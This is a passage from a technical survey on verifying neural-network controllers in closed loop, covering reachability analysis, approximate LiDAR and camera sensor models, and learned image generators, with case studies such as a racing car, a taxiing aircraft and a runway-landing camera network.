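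CLIPPER produced a result for 10 of the 12 problems, CORA for eight, and none of the other tools for more than seven. Eight of the specifications are true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. No tool could prove the other two, which were the quadrotor and a spacecraft docking problem. As with the pendulum, the proofs assume a plant that moves in discrete steps, so they don't automatically apply to continuous motion.

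When reachability analysis fails, it typically produces an inconclusive set, which may be a false alarm. Simulation can help determine whether it is. Akinwande and colleagues simulated runs from sampled starting states for every problem, and the results suggested that the other four specifications are false. A run that enters a bad state proves the system unsafe, at least in the stepwise model. If thousands of runs never enter one, it makes sense to try more splitting or a tool that uses a different set shape.

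### Controllers that act continuously

Controllers usually perform better when they act more often, but this makes step-by-step analysis harder, because the same ten seconds contain more steps and more accumulated error. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, showed this on a taxiing aircraft that must not leave the runway. They joined a camera network to an image generator, so that the combined network takes the state as its input. They then divided the states into 16,384 cells, computed which cells the aircraft can reach from each one, and traced paths backwards from the unsafe cells. They could verify 90% of the cells at one decision per second, 76% at ten, and none at a hundred.

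Their solution is to let the network act continuously and replace it with something that tools for differential equations can handle. In each cell, they approximate the network by a linear formula plus bounded noise:

π(s) = As + b + w, with w between w₁ and w₂.

The noise covers the difference between the formula and the network. If the plant is safe for every w in this range, it is safe with the network.

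In the example plant, suppose a network's output is always within 0.5 of −0.7x. The next x is then within 0.5 of 0.5x, so a car in its lane stays there. The switching rule u = −0.5·sign(x) satisfies this bound, since it differs from −0.7x by 0.5 near the middle of the lane and by 0.2 at the edge. This proves the rule safe without analysing its jump at x = 0. Using a separate formula for each half of the lane would describe the rule exactly, with no noise term.

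The formula for a cell must hold throughout the region the aircraft might reach during a time step, including any part outside the cell, but that region is unknown until the analysis is complete. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimate it from simulated runs, enlarge it by a safety margin and fit the linear formula there by regression. They set w₁ and w₂ to the largest and smallest differences between the formula and the network's output. Then they compute the reachable set, and if it extends outside the estimated region, they enlarge the region and start again.

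With this method they could verify 84% of the cells for a controller that acts continuously, more than with ten decisions per second. The result depends on w₁ and w₂ being correct, which is again an input-output property:

As + b + w₁ ≤ π(s) ≤ As + b + w₂ for every s in the region.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues gave these queries to α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but neither tool returned an answer for about 80% of the cells. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit, and nnenum mostly crashed. Where the tools returned an answer, they usually confirmed the bounds, but in a few cells they found inputs where the network exceeded the bounds by about 5%. They then widened all the noise bounds by 10%, which reduced the verified share only slightly, to 83%. Repeating the queries gave similar results, so the noise bounds remain estimates for most cells and the 83% is not yet proven.

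They suspect that the tools failed because the permitted outputs depend on the input, whereas verifiers usually require a fixed output set. This can't be the whole explanation. For α,β-CROWN, they put the query in the usual form by adding a connection that carries the input through to the output, and most queries still timed out. The network, which has seven layers including the image generator, may have been too hard to bound that tightly. They expect networks that read the state directly to be easier to verify because such networks are usually simpler.

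The method is worth considering for a controller that acts many times per second, when step-by-step tools return sets too large to prove safety. A counterexample to the noise bound is less serious than one to an envelope, because it shows only that the noise range was too small. Engineers can widen the range and repeat the analysis. If the wider noise makes a cell unverifiable, they can divide it into smaller cells, where a linear formula fits the network more closely. If a query is undecided, the safety result depends on an unproved bound.

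## Approximate sensor models for a few readings

To treat the whole loop as one function of the state, a verifier needs a formula for the sensor. No formula matches a real sensor exactly, but an approximate one is enough if its error has a known limit and the proof allows for every error up to that limit.

### The transfer argument

Let ĥ be a formula that predicts the reading from the state, and let S be a set that contains every starting state and no bad state. The argument has two premises:

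1. In every state s in S, each number in the real reading differs from ĥ(s) by at most ε.
2. For every state s in S and every reading o within ε of ĥ(s), the next state f(s, π(o)) is also in S.

If both premises are true, the real loop never leaves S. From any state in S, the real reading is within ε of the prediction, so by the second premise the next state is also in S. For a finite horizon, engineers can instead compute reachable sets that allow for every reading within ε at each step.

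A network verifier can check the second premise with the error as an extra input d. It must show that f(s, π(ĥ(s) + d)) is in S for every s in S and every d whose components lie between −ε and ε. This is a robustness property, but its balls are centered on the predicted readings for all states in S, so together they cover every reading the loop can produce. The action may also change within a ball, as long as the next state stays in S.

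The first premise concerns a physical device, so a verifier cannot check it. Engineers have to put the vehicle in known states, compare the readings with ĥ, and choose an ε that covers the differences with some margin. This gives evidence for the premise but does not prove it. A larger ε makes the first premise more likely to be true but the second harder to prove.

### A vehicle between two walls

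Suppose the example vehicle drives between walls at −2 and 2 and measures its distance to both. The formula is

ĥ(x) = (x + 2, 2 − x),

and the real readings are x + 2 + e₁ and 2 − x + e₂, with errors of at most 0.1. Half their difference is

ŝ = x + (e₁ − e₂)/2,

which is within 0.1 of x, well inside the tolerance of 0.714. With u = −0.7ŝ, a vehicle anywhere in its lane is within 0.57 of the middle after one step, and it eventually stays within about 0.14.

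If a network receives the two readings directly, the query becomes whether

−1 ≤ 1.2x + π(x + 2 + e₁, 2 − x + e₂) ≤ 1

for every x between −1 and 1 and all errors up to 0.1. It has only three inputs, so a small network should be easy to check. It helps that the query contains x and not just the readings. Each reading can be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.1, but the two always add up to between 3.8 and 4.2. A verifier that treated them as independent would also have to prove the network safe for two readings of 3, which this corridor can't produce.

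### Laser scanners that keep their heading

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams in many directions and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) consider a robot that moves among straight-edged obstacles without turning, such as a quadrotor that always faces the same way. They found that each beam's reading is a linear function of the robot's position as long as the beam hits the same wall.

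To find where this is the case, they draw lines backwards along the laser directions from each corner of each obstacle. These lines divide the floor into regions in which each ray always hits the same wall. With 12 corners, 8 lasers produce 137 regions, and 298 lasers produce 142,487, which took 87 seconds to compute.

A solver then checks, for pairs of regions, whether the network could move the robot from one to the other in a single step. The algorithm works backwards from the obstacles to rule out every region from which the robot could hit one. If the robot starts in any of the remaining regions, it stays safe indefinitely.

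Knowing the region also simplifies the network, because it limits which readings are possible and therefore which ReLUs can be active. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons were possible in the region tested. Finding them took less than three seconds, but the same step took three and a half hours for a deeper network with 62 neurons, and that was for one region out of hundreds or thousands.

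The method assumes linear dynamics and a perfect scanner, so ε is 0. Sun and colleagues left scanner errors to future work.

### A racing car that turns

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) applied their tool Verisig to a harder problem, a one-tenth-scale racing car driving through hallways with right-angled turns. A network steers the car using only LiDAR readings. The state consists of the car's position, speed and heading. The throttle is constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

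When the heading can change, the formula for a ray is no longer linear. If the wall is at perpendicular distance d, and the ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, the reading is

d / cos φ.

For a wall half a metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a perpendicular ray by less than a tenth of a millimetre. For a ray at φ = 80 degrees, the same turn can change the reading by 32 centimetres. A small uncertainty in the heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in some of the network's inputs.

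The formula also has to determine which wall each ray hits. Near a turn there are four possible walls, and the model selects one by comparing the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners. A verifier works with a range of possible car states, so a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to analyze both cases. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

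The scanner produces 1,081 rays. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers that received 21 of them, using the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3, and four more that received 41 or 61. All had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take the first turn.

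To limit the approximation error, they divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower if the proof failed, and verified each piece separately. The results for 21 rays, together with the later test drives, were:

| Training algorithm | Neurons per layer | Controllers verified | Average hours per piece | Safe drives, reflective surfaces covered | Safe drives, hallway unmodified |
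|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 of 3 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 of 3 | 3.8 to 6.4 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

With 41 rays, Verisig handled only the smaller network, and two of the 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours. That network took more than 330 hours of total computing time, compared with 53 to 96 hours for networks of the same size and training algorithm with 21 rays. With 61 rays, Verisig could not verify either network.

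The network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the verification time. Most of the rest went into the car's motion and the LiDAR formula, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much. Network size still matters. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons, because the computed sets become too loose for larger ones.

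### From the proof to the real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the first premise of the transfer argument. They parked the car in a known position and compared its scans with the formula's predictions. Excluding reflected rays, more than 90% of the readings were within 5 centimetres of the prediction. They think the larger errors probably came from measuring the car's heading imprecisely.

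This is good accuracy for such a simple formula, but it doesn't complete the argument. The formula they verified has no error term, so the proofs cover only ε = 0. A bound of 5 centimetres would also have to hold for every ray. If each ray independently had a 90% chance of meeting that bound, all 21 would meet it in only 11% of scans.

The remaining errors mattered in the test drives. In a hallway of the same dimensions as the model, each of the 12 controllers drove ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and then ten times without covers. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 drives with the covers and in 72 of 120 without them. One controller with a completed proof crashed in all ten drives without covers.

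Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when there are few reflections. Their data can't really establish this, because only two of the 12 controllers lacked a proof, and those two were safe in 19 of 20 drives with the covers. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm made a larger difference. TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 drives and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60.

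Shiny surfaces were the common cause of the crashes. They can deflect a laser beam so that the scanner receives nothing back and registers a clear path. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by deleting five random rays near the turn, after which four controllers drove safely in 24% to 83% of runs. They tried but failed to train a controller that tolerates missing rays.

Increasing ε would not solve this problem. If a wall is 1 metre away and the scanner reports its maximum of 5 metres, the error is 4 metres. With ε = 4, the model would allow nearly any reading in any state, so the readings would not indicate where the car is and no proof could succeed.

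A better approach is to change the shape of the permitted set. For example, it could contain all scans in which at most five rays read 5 metres and the others are within 5 centimetres of the formula. The transfer argument still works, because it only needs the set to contain the real reading. But there are 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21, so the second premise becomes much harder to check. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and treats the gaps as adversarial noise, which it models with a classifier.

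### Range sensors in 2026

Two systems from 2026 use range readings to verify robots without computing reachable sets for the whole loop.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the controller in two. A large model summarises images and instructions in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons takes this list and, in the indoor tests, 11 LiDAR distances as input and picks the action. Only the small network needs a proof. The properties have the form "if the distances lie in this region, the network does not choose these actions", and they must hold for every possible list from the large model, so a mistake by the large model can't invalidate them.

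The verifier certified 78.9% of the small network's input space in 25 minutes for one version of the indoor robot and 91.2% in 45 minutes for another. The guarantee is probabilistic, with a target of 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. Outside the certified part, a shield replaces unsafe actions.

A physical robot with a similar controller had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. However, 18 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 15% with the shield, at 95% confidence.

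Because these properties refer to distances rather than positions, they don't require a formula ĥ or a map of the building. Someone still has to show that obeying them prevents collisions, which depends on how the robot moves and how accurate its scanner is. If a beam passes through a glass door, the network may drive the robot into the door without violating any property. Corsi and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on properly calibrated sensors.

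*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the network at states recorded during test drives. The network's inputs include 20 LiDAR distances. For each recorded state, a tool computes guaranteed bounds on the robot's speed and turning rate for all inputs within ε = 0.01 of the recorded ones. A simulation then tries nine combinations of speed and turning rate within these bounds and checks whether the robot would hit anything before its next decision.

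In simulation, 99.1% of the states passed the check, and on a real robot 99.2% did. But the collision rate rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8% in 500 real trials. In the simulated drives that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states still passed. One likely reason is that the check covers only the next decision, so a robot can pass it repeatedly while heading somewhere a collision is unavoidable.

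He and colleagues state that their check is not a proof of closed-loop safety. A proof would have to cover all states in an invariant set instead of the recorded ones, and all actions within the bounds instead of nine. It would also need an ε that covers the scanner's real errors, whereas their ε matches the noise scale used in training.

### Errors chosen by an attacker

The second premise of the transfer argument covers every error up to ε, whatever its cause, so the proof also covers an attacker who alters each reading by at most ε. This holds even if the attacker knows the network and the true state and plans the changes far ahead.

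In the corridor, an attacker could make the left reading 0.1 too short and the right one 0.1 too long at every step. The estimate is then always 0.1 too low, and the vehicle drifts towards the worst case of 0.14 and stays there, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. A proof that assumes a particular noise distribution doesn't cover such an attack. For example, *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) models the racing car's scanner with uniform random noise on each ray, but an attacker has no reason to choose errors that way.

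The vehicle's guarantee holds for errors of up to 0.714 in both readings, including the sensor's own errors. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the guarantee covers attacks that add at most 0.614.

The proof does not cover stronger attackers. Someone who blocks a beam or creates a false echo can change a reading by metres. Replaying an old scan can also change readings by more than ε. The racing car scans ten times per second and moves up to 24 centimetres between scans, so even the previous scan can differ from the current one by far more than 5 centimetres. The proof also does not cover attacks on the steering commands or the network's weights, because it assumes that f and π are correct.

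### How the formula fails in practice

Most failures of the first premise do not require an attacker:

- **Reflections.** These were the main cause of the racing car's crashes.
- **Missing returns.** Suppose the example vehicle is in the middle of its corridor, the right-hand beam doesn't come back, and the sensor reports a maximum range of 5. The estimate is then (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, and the controller steers the vehicle to 1.05, which is out of its lane after a single step.
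- **Unmodelled obstacles.** If someone leaves a box in the hallway, the scanner may measure it perfectly, but ĥ still predicts the distance to the wall behind it. The set of bad states doesn't include the box either, so even a valid proof about the walls would not rule out hitting it.
- **Corners.** A ray that just misses a corner may travel several metres farther than one that hits it. If the real corner is a centimetre away from its position in the model, the prediction for such a ray can be wrong by metres. Near corners, the permitted set therefore has to include both readings.
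- **Hardware limits.** Ivanov and colleagues found their scanner unreliable beyond 5 metres and, because of a hardware fault, did not use the outermost 20 degrees on each side.

Some of these failures are easy to detect while the vehicle is running. With the missing return, the two readings add up to 7 instead of about 4, and no vehicle in its lane can be 5 away from a wall. The controller can discard that reading and use the other one, since the left-hand distance minus 2 also gives x to within 0.1. But this works only if the fault makes the readings inconsistent with the corridor. If the left reading is too short by 0.8 and the right one too long by 0.8, they still add up to 4, and the controller needs another sensor to detect the error.

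## Why approximate sensor models fail for camera images

The transfer argument works only if some ε is large enough to cover the sensor's real errors but small enough for the network to tolerate. Such an ε often exists for a few distance readings but usually doesn't for camera images, as an example with one row of pixels shows.

### One row of pixels

Suppose the example car finds its position x with a row of 100 pixels that spans the lane from −1 to 1. Each pixel records 0 (black) if its centre lies to the left of x and 1 (white) otherwise. The formula ĥ predicts the whole row from x.

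Suppose the formula places the edge a hundredth of a pixel too far to the left. The predicted row still matches the real one for most positions of the car, but for some positions the centre of a pixel lies between the predicted edge and the real one. That pixel is white in the prediction but black in the real image. The first premise has to hold at every position, so ε must be 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the permitted images then include every possible row, wherever the car is.

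This makes the first premise true, but the second is now false for every network. To stay in its lane, the car needs an action of −0.2 or lower at x = 1 and 0.2 or higher at x = −1. Since the same images are permitted at both positions, the network would have to respond to each one with an action that meets both conditions, which is impossible. Better calibration doesn't help unless it is perfect, because any misplacement of the edge gives ε = 1.

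Greyscale cameras reduce the effect. A pixel that an edge partly covers records a shade of grey, so misplacing the edge by a tenth of a pixel changes that shade by about a tenth of the contrast. Misplacing it by a whole pixel still produces a change of the full contrast, and real calibration errors can be that large. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) compared a geometric formula for a road sign with images from a real camera. The corners of the sign were up to about 3 pixels off at a resolution of 640 by 480, and less than 1 pixel at low resolution.

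*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computer-generated images change when the camera moves slightly. Colour changes are given on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. In a scene reconstructed from photographs of a tree stump, the camera moved by up to 0.002 of the scene's length units in each direction. The average pixel varied by 0.01 and the worst one by 0.41. In a synthetic scene, with movements of up to 0.02 units and rotations of up to about a tenth of a degree, the figures were 0.07 and 1.20. A formula that assumed a slightly wrong camera position would make similar errors. Its typical error would be tiny, but ε has to cover the error at the worst pixel.

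### Several images for one position

So far the image has depended only on the car's position. In the TaxiNet study, Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the same aircraft position can produce many different images because light, weather and temporary sensor faults vary. The sensor is then not a function of the state, so no formula ĥ(s) can match it. If a painted line has a brightness of 0.9 in sunshine and 0.3 at dusk, any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.3 in one of the two cases.

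Some of this variation is easy to include. An engineer can model a change in overall lighting with two extra numbers, a contrast factor and a brightness offset, and have the verifier cover a range of both. It is much harder to find a few numbers that describe every pattern of puddles, skid marks, snow and shadows. If the model leaves these patterns out, the first premise is false whenever one of them appears, and enlarging ε to cover them has the same result as with the misplaced edge.

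### The cost of many pixels

Suppose that the first premise did hold with a small ε. The second would still be difficult, because small errors in many pixels can add up. The simplest network to analyse is a linear read-out, which multiplies each of the d input numbers by a weight and adds the results:

ŝ = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w_d·o_d.

If every input can be wrong by ε, the worst case is that each error has the same sign as its weight. The estimate then changes by

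ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

To compare inputs of different sizes, fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. In a typical vector of this length, one that points in a random direction, the average size of a weight is about √(2/(πd)). The d weights together give a worst-case change of about

ε·√(2d/π).

The last column below shows the largest ε that keeps this change within 0.714, the estimation error the example car can tolerate anywhere in its lane:

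| Input | Numbers (d) | Worst-case change | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 laser readings | 21 | 3.7ε | 0.20 |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 44ε | 0.016 |
| Colour image, 360 × 200 | 216,000 | 371ε | 0.0019 |

The last row is for images the size of TaxiNet's. A camera that stores 256 levels of brightness rounds each value by up to 0.00196 on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding alone could use up the whole tolerance.

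Real errors would rarely be this harmful. If each pixel were wrong by ε in a random direction, independently of the others, most of the errors would cancel, and the estimate would typically change by about ε regardless of the number of pixels. But a proof based on the second premise has to allow for the worst combination of errors, which would change the estimate 371 times as much for the largest image.

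### Images the camera could never take

The number of pixels is only part of the cause, because some read-outs do not become more sensitive as it grows. If each of the d pixels has weight 1/d, the read-out computes an average, and changing every pixel by ε changes the average by at most ε, for any d.

The car with the row of pixels can use such a read-out. It counts the black pixels and computes

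ŝ = −1 + 0.02 × (number of black pixels).

For a perfect row, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true position, and each flipped pixel adds at most 0.02 to the error. With u = −0.7ŝ, the car stays in its lane even if 35 of the 100 pixels are wrong, and misplacing an edge by a hundredth of a pixel flips only one. The car is safe, but the ε argument can't prove it because the set allowed by ε = 1 includes rows in which all 100 pixels are wrong.

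The problem is the shape of the permitted set. A row with a single edge has only 101 possible forms, one for each number of black pixels from 0 to 100. The box of all rows within ε = 1 contains 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and nearly all of them are noise that no position of the car could produce. A better set would contain only the rows that differ from the predicted row in at most one pixel. This is the same kind of fix as permitting a few missing laser returns, and it is enough for a proof here.

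For ordinary images, such a set is harder to describe. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, observe that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. A box around the original image would have to be "vacuously loose" to include the new one. But the new image is easy to describe as the old scene from another angle, so the verifier needs a formula for how the pixels change together.

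With an exact formula, ε is 0 and the box disappears. Each of the 101 possible rows then corresponds to one short interval of positions, so an engineer only has to run the network once per row and check that its action is safe throughout that interval.

### A pinhole camera written as a network

NNLander-VeriF, Santa Cruz and Shoukry's 2022 method, comes close to this ideal for a camera. The two runway edges in its simplified scene are 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart, and the aircraft approaches them at 25 metres per second. The images are black and white and measure 16 by 16 pixels.

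An ideal pinhole camera with focal length F shows a point at sideways position X and distance Z at the image position F·X/Z. A ReLU network can't compute this division exactly, because it can compute only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of by its position and pitch. This change of coordinates moves the division into the equations of motion, which the network verifier doesn't have to handle.

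What remains is to work out which pixels the runway edge crosses. For each of the four sides of a pixel, the method makes two comparisons. The edge crosses the side if the ends of the side lie on opposite sides of the runway edge, and the ends of the runway edge lie on opposite sides of the pixel's side. Each comparison asks whether two numbers a and b have the same sign. They do exactly when

|a + b| = |a| + |b|,

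and an absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). One of the coordinates is a product of the others, which makes a and b linear in the coordinates. The construction takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 for a 16 by 16 image.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, although the last step strictly needs a hard threshold, which ReLUs can only approximate.

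The controller that receives this camera network's images has two layers of 128 neurons and outputs a rate of change of pitch. Together, the two networks map a few coordinates to an action. A verifier that analyses them as one network considers only images that the modelled camera can produce, whereas the ε box also included images that it cannot.

### Searching backwards for the tolerance

Santa Cruz and Shoukry use the combined network to analyse the safety of the closed loop. They divide the coordinates into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 regions and calculate where the aircraft goes next from the centre of each. An aircraft that starts elsewhere in a region may end up in a different place, because its starting point is different and the network may choose a different action there.

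The second effect depends on how much the network's output varies within a region. They could have asked a verifier for a bound on this variation, but they expected the bounds to be too loose to be useful. So they search for the largest variation that the loop can tolerate:

1. Assume that within each region the action differs by at most μ from the action at the centre.
2. Build a finite model with one state per region, and add a transition to every region the aircraft could reach under this assumption.
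3. Check whether the model can reach the unsafe region. If it can't, increase μ and repeat.
4. Take the largest μ that passes, and ask a network verifier to prove for each region that the action really stays within μ of the action at the centre.

The last step is a local robustness query over a ball of aircraft states instead of images. The tolerance also comes from the plant, so robustness here is directly connected to safety.

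The experiment increased μ from 0.1 to 1.1. Building and checking the model took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 seconds for the largest. The network verifier, PeregriNN, then took an average of 76 seconds per region. The published timings cover regions 1 to 500 and 100 random regions. At 76 seconds each, all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network satisfies the specification, but the specification only requires the aircraft to avoid one unsafe region, around an altitude of 200 metres with a pitch of 1 radian at a particular point of the approach. The model check covers only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

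### How wide the transitions are

The transitions in the finite model depend on a bound on how far apart two aircraft can be after one step if they start in the same region. The published bound is

√8 · √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²) · e^τ + √(V(e^{2τ} − 1)) · μ.

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the distances from the centre of the region in each coordinate, τ is the time step of 0.1 seconds, and V is the speed of 25 metres per second. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give the precision of their grid as 1. With this value for all three distances and μ = 1.1, the bound is

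5.41 + 2.59 = 8.0.

Each coordinate runs from 0 to 16. A spread of 8 in each direction covers the whole range if the aircraft's next state is in the middle, and at least half of it otherwise. The figure of 4,096 regions suggests that 1 is the full width of a region. In that case, the distances from the centre are at most 0.5 and the spread is 5.3 in each direction, which still covers up to two-thirds of the range in a tenth of a second.

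With transitions this wide, the model should allow jumps from a large share of the regions straight into the unsafe one. The check would therefore probably have failed unless the implementation used tighter bounds than the published ones. A more robust network would not have helped much, because even if the network always gave the same output, the first term alone would leave a spread of 5.41, or 2.71 with the smaller regions. The reported safety result therefore calls for some caution, but the problem lies in the model of the aircraft's motion and doesn't affect the idea of writing the camera as a network.

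Santa Cruz and Shoukry list other limitations of their method. A function made of linear pieces may not capture a realistic scene exactly, and the method can't include noise in the images. More pixels make the verification slower. They left curved shapes, uncertain camera parameters and wind to future work.

### Scenes made of moving parts

Estornell and colleagues extended geometric models to colour images with several moving objects. They object that NNLander-VeriF is exact because it allows only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift. Their method divides the scene into parts and moves each part separately, depending on the state. For example, in Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms, the first arm rotates by its joint angle, while the second rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first.

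An existing tool called DeepG computes two linear formulas for each pixel of each part, which give lower and upper bounds on the pixel's value for every angle in a given range. The method then layers the parts over the background and passes the formulas through the controller and the equations of motion. Because the formulas for different pixels contain the same angles, the verifier keeps some information about how the pixels change together, which would be lost if each pixel had a separate range.

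Estornell and colleagues tested this on three standard control tasks with images of up to 100 by 100 colour pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding the images for one step took up to 26 seconds at this size. The reachable sets stayed tight enough to be useful for several steps. This is an advance on a 16 by 16 black-and-white image, but an invariant would cover an unlimited number of steps.

Higher resolutions tended to give looser sets, especially for Acrobot. Estornell and colleagues can't tell whether larger images are inherently harder to bound, because each resolution had its own controller and some controllers may behave more erratically. They consider the method well suited to simulators, where the division into parts and the link between state and image are available. Using it on a real robot would also require a guarantee that the simulator matches the camera.

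### Realistic scenes

The *Abstract Rendering* method handles much more detailed scenes. It uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as hundreds of thousands of coloured, partly transparent blobs that a program fits to a set of images. The method computes lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. These bounds are sound for the splat scene, but checking whether the splats match the real place again requires measurement.

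The bounds vary greatly in tightness. Li and colleagues moved the camera sideways by up to 0.05 units in a garden scene with 524,407 blobs. The average pixel varied by 0.08 across sampled images, but the computed bounds were 1.10 apart on average, out of a possible 1.73. For the tree stump, the corresponding figures were 0.01 and 0.12.

Dividing the camera's range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. For a scene with pine trees, doubling the number of pieces from 100 to 200 reduced the average gap between the bounds from 0.47 to 0.41, compared with 0.18 in sampled images. The running time rose from 48 to 82 minutes, for images of only 72 by 72 pixels. A closed-loop proof would need such bounds for every region of the state space, and the network would still have to handle every image within those bounds.

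### Bounding the error of a pose estimate

Santa Cruz and colleagues (2026) use a geometric camera model to bound the error of a perception network instead of verifying a controller. The network estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or the markings on a runway. The error bound is the accuracy guarantee that an assume-guarantee proof needs for the perception network.

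They test the network on a grid of poses and add a margin for the poses in between:

error ≤ E + (η + δ)(L_c·L_n + 1).

E is the largest error on the grid, and η is the grid's step size. δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_c limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_n limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. A symmetrical object can look the same from very different angles, which would make δ large, so the operating range excludes such angles.

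The road sign test covered 1.58 million poses at distances of 0.35 to 1.5 metres, in steps of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. The largest position error on the grid was 375 millimetres, which the formula raises to a certified bound of 434 millimetres. The median error was 57 millimetres. A conventional geometric method had a median error of only 4 millimetres, but it gave no usable estimate for 14% of the poses and sometimes got the orientation wrong by almost 80 degrees.

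The certified bound has a gap, caused by the same jump that invalidated the ε argument. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_c to 1, so the image may change by at most 1 for each millimetre the camera moves. But two different black-and-white images differ in at least one pixel, which counts as a change of at least 1. Any two poses less than a millimetre apart would therefore have to produce identical images, and moving the camera in half-millimetre steps would never change the image. No finite L_c describes a camera whose black-and-white image changes as it moves, so the margin of 58 millimetres is not proved. Their tests on synthetic images don't settle whether the margin holds, because the test poses came from the same grid.

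Santa Cruz and colleagues' noise model, however, avoids the ε box by allowing a limited number of pixels to be wrong, by any amount and anywhere in the image. If the outline of a sign is 600 pixels long and the camera model misplaces it by 3 pixels, up to about 1,800 pixels flip, or 0.6% of a 640 by 480 image. An ε box large enough to include those changes would include every possible image. The allowance does not cover a large object in front of the sign or a change in overall lighting, both of which they explicitly exclude. They remove background objects in a separate step, which works only if the background leaves enough space around the target.

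*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also computes certified pose estimates from a geometric camera model. The estimates cover all six dimensions of the camera's pose, three for position and three for rotation.

All of these methods require knowing the geometry of what the camera sees. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that geometric bounds work well in structured settings such as runway landings and lane keeping, but struggle in unstructured ones. Nobody has an equation that turns the state into an image of a busy street, so they train a neural network to generate the images.

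## Replacing the camera with a learned image generator

An image generator is a neural network g that draws a picture for a given state s. Most generators also take a few extra numbers z, which researchers call latent variables and which account for differences between pictures of the same state. If g stands in for the camera, one turn of the loop becomes

s_next = f(s, π(g(s, z))),

and every part has a formula again, because g is a set of known weights like any other network. Building such a proof takes four steps:

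1. Collect images from a camera or simulator, each with the state it shows.
2. Train g to reproduce the images from the states.
3. Join g to the controller. One network outputs an image and the other takes an image as input, so together they form a single network from (s, z) to the action.
4. Choose a range Z for the latent variables and run a closed-loop verifier on the joined network.

The verifier still has to bound the images in the middle of the joined network. But the ranges of s and z determine which images are possible, so nobody has to specify them separately.

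### Taxiing with 8 × 16 pixels

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for a taxiing aircraft. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) As in the taxiing experiment of Lin and colleagues, the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A perception network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading θ, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

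Even at 8 by 16 grey pixels, the pictures give 128 inputs, too many to divide into cells. The joined network has four inputs, two for the state and two for the latent variables.

Their generator is one of two networks trained against each other in a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). It produces an image from a state and a random z. The other network, the discriminator, receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

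The 10,000 training images come from a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. The state doesn't include the aircraft's distance along the runway, but that distance affects the image, for example by bringing a dash of the centreline into view. Katz and colleagues added the latent variables to capture such differences.

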